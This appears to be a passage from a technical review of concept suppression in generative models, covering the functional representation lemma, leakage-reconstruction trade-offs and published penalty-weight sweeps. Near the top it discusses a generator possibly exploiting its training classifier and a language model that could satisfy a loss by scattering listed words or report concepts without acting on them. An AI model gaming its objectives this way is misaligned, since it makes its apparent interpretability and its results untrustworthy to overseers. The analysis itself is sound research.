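A generator trained against a classifier may learn to produce images that the classifier labels with the concept but that don't show it. Small changes to an image can make a network classify a face as smiling when no person would see a smile. The search-based edits of Kulkarni and colleagues use an algorithm designed for adversarial attacks of this kind, though it targets the encoder and keeps the change to $w$ small.

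To guard against this, Kulkarni and colleagues score the edits with separate classifiers, which have a different architecture and higher accuracy than the ones used in training. Both sets of classifiers learned from the same kind of labelled photographs, however, and may make the same mistakes, so the researchers also asked people to pick out the images that showed a concept. The figures are the percentages of edits that succeeded.

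| | Smiling: classifier | Smiling: people | Female: classifier | Female: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped scores | 65.9 | 77.3 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Search, autoencoder | 76.6 | 78.7 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Search, concept controller | 77.4 | 77.4 | 26.9 | 19.9 |

If the edits had merely fooled the classifiers, people would have accepted fewer of them than the classifiers did. For the swapped scores, which the intervention losses train, people accepted as many or more. People accepted the concept controller's edits to "female" less often, by seven points, but with about 100 images per concept, that difference could be chance. The study covers only two easily recognised concepts. The paper doesn't report how often the training classifier accepted the edits. If that rate were much higher than the separate classifier's, it would be direct evidence that the generator had learned to exploit the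 training classifier.

A commenter on the forum page *Steerling-8B* raised a related worry, that training activations to match concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The respond loss has this weakness, because a model can report a concept without acting on it. The express loss was meant to fix this, but it rewards the use of listed words, so a model could satisfy it by scattering those words through the text. This is unlikely to be the main effect, because quality rose in the matched comparison. The judge in that comparison was a different model told to judge by meaning, though Guide Labs did not check its steering scores against human readers.

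## Why stronger suppression can lower generation quality

Suppression affected quality very differently across the systems described so far. An adversary barely changed perplexity on three text datasets but nearly doubled it on a fourth. Image generators had almost the same FID with a concept bottleneck as without one. Dropping Steerling's remainder removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance on a benchmark. A result from information theory implies that a perfectly clean free channel need not reduce reconstruction quality, so these losses must depend on how the models work in practice.

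### A clean code that loses nothing

The result is the functional representation lemma, which Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, extend. In the notation used here, for any sample $x$ and concepts $c$ there is a variable $u$, independent of $c$, such that $c$ and $u$ together determine $x$ exactly:

$$I(u;c)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x = g(c,u)$$

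As an example, let the sample be a person's height and the concept their sex. Suppose there are equally many women and men, and their heights are normally distributed with means of 164 and 177 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm in each group. If $u$ is the raw height, guessing "man" for everyone above 170.5 cm and "woman" for everyone else is right 82 percent of the time, so $u$ leaks the concept.

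Now let $u$ be each person's height percentile within their own sex. Percentiles have the same uniform distribution among women and men, so $u$ contains no information about sex. The decoder can still recover the height from $u$ if it is also given the sex. For example, a woman of 171 cm is at the 84th percentile for women, and the decoder can convert that percentile back to 171 cm.

In principle, the same construction works for an image, one pixel at a time, with each pixel's percentile calculated among images that share the same concepts and earlier pixels. For discrete variables, *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (2022) extends the lemma to any amount of leakage below $I(x;c)$. The lowest possible reconstruction error would therefore be zero at every level of leakage.

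A clean code also helps when the model generates new samples. Drawing a sex and a height percentile within that sex independently gives the right mix of heights for each sex, whereas using raw height instead of the percentile gives far too many women of 185 cm.

But the lemma doesn't determine what an edit should do. If a user changes the sex of the 171 cm woman and keeps her percentile, the result is a man of 184 cm. Counting men's percentiles from the top would also satisfy the lemma, but the result would be a man of 170 cm. This is again the reference ambiguity described by Szabó and colleagues.

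### Prediction from the free channel alone

The percentile is enough only because the decoder also receives the sex. Without it, independence has an unavoidable cost. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this for a classifier whose yes/no predictions are independent of group membership. If $y$ is the correct answer, the error rates in the two groups satisfy

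$$\text{Err}_0+\text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; \big|P(y=1\mid c=0)-P(y=1\mid c=1)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier must predict from the percentile alone whether someone is taller than 177 cm, as 50 percent of men and 3 percent of women are. It must answer "yes" equally often for both sexes, so its error rates for men and women add up to at least 47 percentage points. This lower bound is zero when the true rates are equal. Zhao and Gordon also show that approximate independence reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

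This bound matters if someone reuses the free channel for another purpose, such as predicting a disease from a cell's free code. It doesn't apply to a decoder that receives the correct concepts.

It also doesn't apply if the penalty removes information only within each class. In *Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on bird pictures, where 95 percent of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. Their classifier predicted the type of bird from a 64-number code, while the penalty removed information about the background within each type. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty reduced a non-linear probe's leakage score from 37.4 to 9.2, where 0 is chance and 50 is the maximum, and raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 68.6 to 71.7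 percent. Suppression probably helped because the background is misleading for the rare combinations.

### Wrong, missing and coarse labels

A real decoder receives predicted concepts, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose the predicted sex is wrong for 5 percent of people, while $u$ is the height percentile within the true sex. A wrong prediction then makes the reconstructed height wrong by 13 cm. Even if the decoder outputs the probability-weighted average of the two possible heights, its mean squared error is about 8 cm², whereas a decoder given raw height would have no error.

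The encoder can avoid this error by using the percentile within the predicted sex. Reconstruction is then exact again, but $u$ leaks a little about the true sex, because a woman misclassified as a man usually has a low height percentile among men. A penalty that compares $u$ with predictions, as Steerling's does, permits this solution, whereas one based on true labels rules it out and so makes reconstruction worse.

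Missing labels have a similar effect. If the decoder receives "unknown" instead of a sex, each percentile could mean two heights 13 cm apart, one for each sex. The best guess is halfway between them, which is wrong by 6.5 cm for everyone without a label.

Coarse labels cause a different problem. Suppose "glasses" covers both sunglasses and reading glasses, so $u$ has to record which kind a person wears. If $u$ has an entry with the values "sunglasses", "reading glasses" and "none", that entry reveals whether the person wears glasses. To avoid this, faces without glasses would also need to be assigned one of the two kinds at random, in the same proportions as faces with glasses, and the decoder would have to ignore the entry when there are no glasses. Dropping the entry is a simpler way to satisfy the penalty, but then the decoder has to draw something between clear and tinted lenses.

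### Correlated features

Suppose half of the photographs in a dataset show lipstick. Eye make-up appears in 80 percent of the photographs with lipstick and 20 percent of those without. If $u$ records eye make-up directly, it leaks 0.28 bits about lipstick. The encoder can remove this leak by dropping eye make-up from $u$, but that also discards 0.72 bits of detail that the decoder can't get from the lipstick label. The decoder will then get the eye make-up wrong on at least a fifth of the faces.

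Alternatively, $u$ can record whether the eye make-up *matches* the lipstick. It matches in 80 percent of the faces in both groups, so this code leaks nothing about the lipstick and still allows exact reconstruction. But if a user adds lipstick to a bare face and leaves $u$ at "matches", the decoder adds eye make-up as well.

The direct code leaks, but it works better for a user who wants to change only the lipstick. Here the trade-off is between leakage and edit precision, and image quality doesn't suffer. A penalty on the conditional leakage $I(u;c\mid r)$ would not affect eye make-up, but the legitimate features $r$ are rarely available.

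*MidSteer* provides some evidence that suppressing a concept damages related features. It tests removing horses from the output of an already trained image generator. At a medium strength, two methods lowered the score for how well the images matched "horse" from 72.1 to about 52. With CASteer, the FID was 45.3 for motorcycle pictures and 93.0 for cow pictures. With the other method, it was 10.0 and 20.9. Both methods damaged cow pictures more than motorcycle pictures, as one would expect if cows and horses share features. But the damage also differed more than fourfold between the methods, even though they removed the concept about equally well, so much of it came from the method. Neither method trains a free channel, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to models that have one.

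### What the encoder needs

The lemma allows $u$ to depend on both $x$ and $c$, but an encoder usually receives only $x$. If it receives a height without the sex, a woman and a man of 171 cm get the same code, or the same distribution of codes. For the decoder to return 171 cm for both, the code has to identify the height, so it leaks exactly as much about sex as the raw height does. If the encoder can't determine the concept from the sample, perfect suppression and perfect reconstruction may be incompatible.

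Most photographs show whether someone is smiling, so this is a minor problem for faces. It could be more serious for a concept such as drug treatment, which may change a cell's gene expression only slightly. Giving the encoder the labels would solve the problem wherever they are available.

A clean code may also need randomness and extra capacity. Suppose half of smiling mouths are broad, but only a quarter of unsmiling ones. Recording "broad" or "narrow" takes two code values and leaks 0.05 bits about the smile. A clean code needs at least three:

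| Code value | Share of faces in each group | Mouth if smiling | Mouth if not smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | broad | broad |
| B | 25% | broad | narrow |
| C | 50% | narrow | narrow |

The encoder has to output A or B at random for a broad smile, and C twice as often as B for a narrow, unsmiling mouth. A deterministic encoder with these inputs can't produce such a code.

In this example, the clean code has an entropy of 1.5 bits, compared with 0.95 for the leaky one. With only two codebook entries, the model would either leak or reconstruct less accurately. A capacity limit can therefore make it harder to learn the clean code that a suppression penalty is meant to produce. *Information Spectrum Converse for Minimum Entropy Couplings and Functional Representations* (2023) studies how small the entropy of a clean code can be.

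### Competing gradients

Even when a clean code exists and the network can represent it, training has to get there from a leaky one. Suppose the encoder starts with raw height and subtracts $13t$ cm for men, while the decoder adds back $13s$ cm. At $t=0$ the code is raw height, and at $t=1$ it no longer reveals sex. With a reconstruction weight $A$ and a penalty weight $B$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = A(s-t)^2 + B(1-t)^2$$

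Both terms are zero at $s=t=1$, so suppression adds no reconstruction error in the end. But the penalty moves the encoder first, and the decoder has to catch up. If $B$ is much smaller than $A$ and training takes small gradient steps, the gap between them settles at about $B(1-t)/2A$. Doubling the penalty's weight therefore doubles the gap and quadruples the temporary reconstruction error. This may be part of why Fader Networks needed to increase the adversary's weight slowly. In a real model, training may end before the decoder catches up, or a changing adversary may keep the encoder moving.

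Some penalties provide no useful gradient for training the encoder. Yu and colleagues consider a code $u=(z,ac)$, where $z$ is random noise, $c$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $a$ sets the strength of the copied concept. The exact mutual information between $u$ and $c$ is one bit for every positive $a$ and falls to zero only at $a=0$, so its gradient is zero until the copy has disappeared.

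Yu and colleagues measure the information after adding noise at several levels, so a fainter copy of the concept counts as a smaller leak. This reduced the distance between the two values of the copy to below 0.1 in all ten runs, compared with four of ten without the noise. A designer who sees no progress without the noise might raise the penalty's weight, but that would mostly amplify errors in the estimated gradient. They also point out that a generator with constant output has no dependence to penalise, so the method needs a separate loss that rewards good output.

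A larger free channel may not resolve the conflict. *GenFirst* (2026) trains an image autoencoder together with a generative model of its codes. The generative model's loss does not involve named concepts, but it competes with reconstruction. Raising the number of dimensions from 16 to 128 allowed a somewhat larger weight on that loss, but reconstruction still worsened once the weight exceeded about 0.1.

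### Published sweeps of the penalty's weight

Measuring the combined effect of these causes requires training the same model at several penalty weights, which few studies have done. Madsen and colleagues reported a "small, fixed scaling offset", but they compared a model with and without a whole concept module, which doesn't isolate the effect of suppression.

The most relevant sweep is in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do, 2026). Its image autoencoder has a 64-number code for the class, such as which digit an image shows, and a 128-number "style" code, which is the free channel. An ordinary penalty pushes the overall distribution of style codes towards a standard Gaussian. Class information can still leak into the style code, because each class can occupy its own region as long as the regions together form a Gaussian. Bach and colleagues therefore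 add a penalty that compares each class's style codes separately with the same Gaussian.

They tested six weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Both have ten classes, so a probe would score about 10 percent by guessing. SSIM measures how closely a reconstruction matches the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Weight | MNIST: probe (%) | FID | SSIM | CIFAR-10: probe (%) | FID | SSIM |
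|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 74.0 | 0.983 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 0.706 |
| 0.03 | 99.8 | 62.8 | 0.983 | 69.3 | 79.1 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 99.3 | 52.6 | 0.983 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 0.710 |
| 0.3 | 84.5 | 59.4 | 0.982 | 51.3 | 72.0 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 42.6 | 43.4 | 0.979 | 30.2 | 74.4 | 0.708 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 41.5 | 0.977 | 28.5 | 76.1 | 0.702 |

Leakage fell a great deal while reconstruction barely changed, which is close to the flat line that the lemma allows. The FID, which Bach and colleagues computed on new images, mostly improved. To generate these images, the sampler draws the class code and the style code independently. Such pairs are rare in a leaky model's training, so removing the leak makes the sampler's pairs more like the training pairs.

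They prove that the total mismatch between the two kinds of pair is the sum of four non-negative terms, including the leak $I(u;c)$ and the dependence between the two codes within a class. Gradient reversal lowered the probe's accuracy on MNIST to 21 percent but left their measure of this dependence essentially unchanged. Removing leakage is therefore necessary but not sufficient for correct sampling.

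The FID also gives little information about whether the images show the requested class. In a separate pair of MNIST models, a penalty weight of 1 raised the share of images with the requested digit from 16 to 66 percent. Without the penalty, many images were clear pictures of the wrong digit.

The results are also limited because each row comes from a single training run and the probe is linear. Its accuracy is measured on about 410 test images, so a difference of 2 or 3 points could be chance. On CIFAR-10, two models trained without the penalty had probe accuracies of 81.7 and 86.9 percent. The photographs are also blurry at every weight, so this sweep might not reveal a loss of fine detail that would be obvious with a sharper generator.

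Work on attribute sliders gives a less favourable result. In *CompSlider* (2025), a loss that separates the attributes reduced unwanted changes to other attributes but made image structure less consistent. Adding a loss to preserve structure corrected this and separated the attributes further, but narrowed the range over which the sliders worked. The comparison was between training with and without each loss, so it doesn't show whether a smaller weight would have avoided the problem.

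Other experiments show that increasing a loss weight or noise level can improve generation quality up to a point and then reduce it. *ORCA* (2026) tested a loss intended to make image generators combine objects correctly, and reports an FID of 32.5 at a weight of 0.1, 27.6 at 1 and 31.4 at 2. *From Core to Detail* (2026) varied the amount of noise in a face model with unlabelled features, using five or six runs per setting. The best FID was 29.8 at a noise level of 0.05, compared with about 34 at both 0.01 and 0.1. Neither experiment penalised concept leakage, but both show that testing only a low and a high setting can miss the best one.

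### How to read a sweep

A useful sweep would plot leakage, steerability and quality at each suppression weight. Newly trained probes should measure leakage, and quality needs more than one metric. Reconstruction error shows whether the two channels still describe the original sample, while FID on new samples also depends on how well independently drawn codes fit together. FID on edited samples can reveal damage that appears only after an intervention.

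*Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (2026) shows how FID alone can mislead. Its largest adjustment to an image decoder produced the lowest FID for images generated from text. But it also raised the FID of reconstructions to about 4.9, and an automatic preference score favoured the adjusted images in only 24 to 28 percent of cases.

The shape of the curves can help identify why reconstruction quality falls. If leakage falls while quality stays level, the encoder has probably found something like the percentile code. If both fall from the start, the penalty may be deleting correlated features, or the encoder may lack information about the concepts. If leakage has stopped falling but quality continues to drop, the extra penalty weight has no benefit. These patterns are only clues, because a free channel that loses all its information also loses its concept information. When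 Bach and colleagues reduced the size of the style code, the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.9 to 44.0 percent, and they warn that part of such a drop may reflect a weaker representation.

Telling a real difference from chance requires several training runs at each weight. In the bird experiment of Yu and colleagues, the average leakage score over five runs was 9.2 for their method and 12.2 for an adversary, with standard deviations of 5.5 and 3.7. The gap is only about one standard error, too small to establish which method leaks less. The CLUB penalty was clearly worse than their method, with a score of 21.0 and a standard deviation of 2.6. The ranking can also depend on the probe, since a kernel-based penalty had less linear leakage than the method of Yu and colleagues but more non-linear leakage.

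The results also depend on how much of the sample the named concepts describe. Zabounidis and colleagues note that with a complete set of concepts, a penalty can damage the free channel without visibly reducing performance. They expect suppression to reduce performance when the concepts are useless for the task. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* therefore includes datasets with some concepts removed. It reports averages and standard deviations over three runs.

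One way to measure a generator's completeness is to report its quality without a free channel. In the MNIST experiments of Bach and colleagues, a version with only the class code reached an FID of 27, better than any model in their sweep, though its 64-number class code could also carry some style. The face generator of Ismail and colleagues produced much worse images without its free channel, so a penalty that seems harmless on digits may reduce image quality much more on faces.
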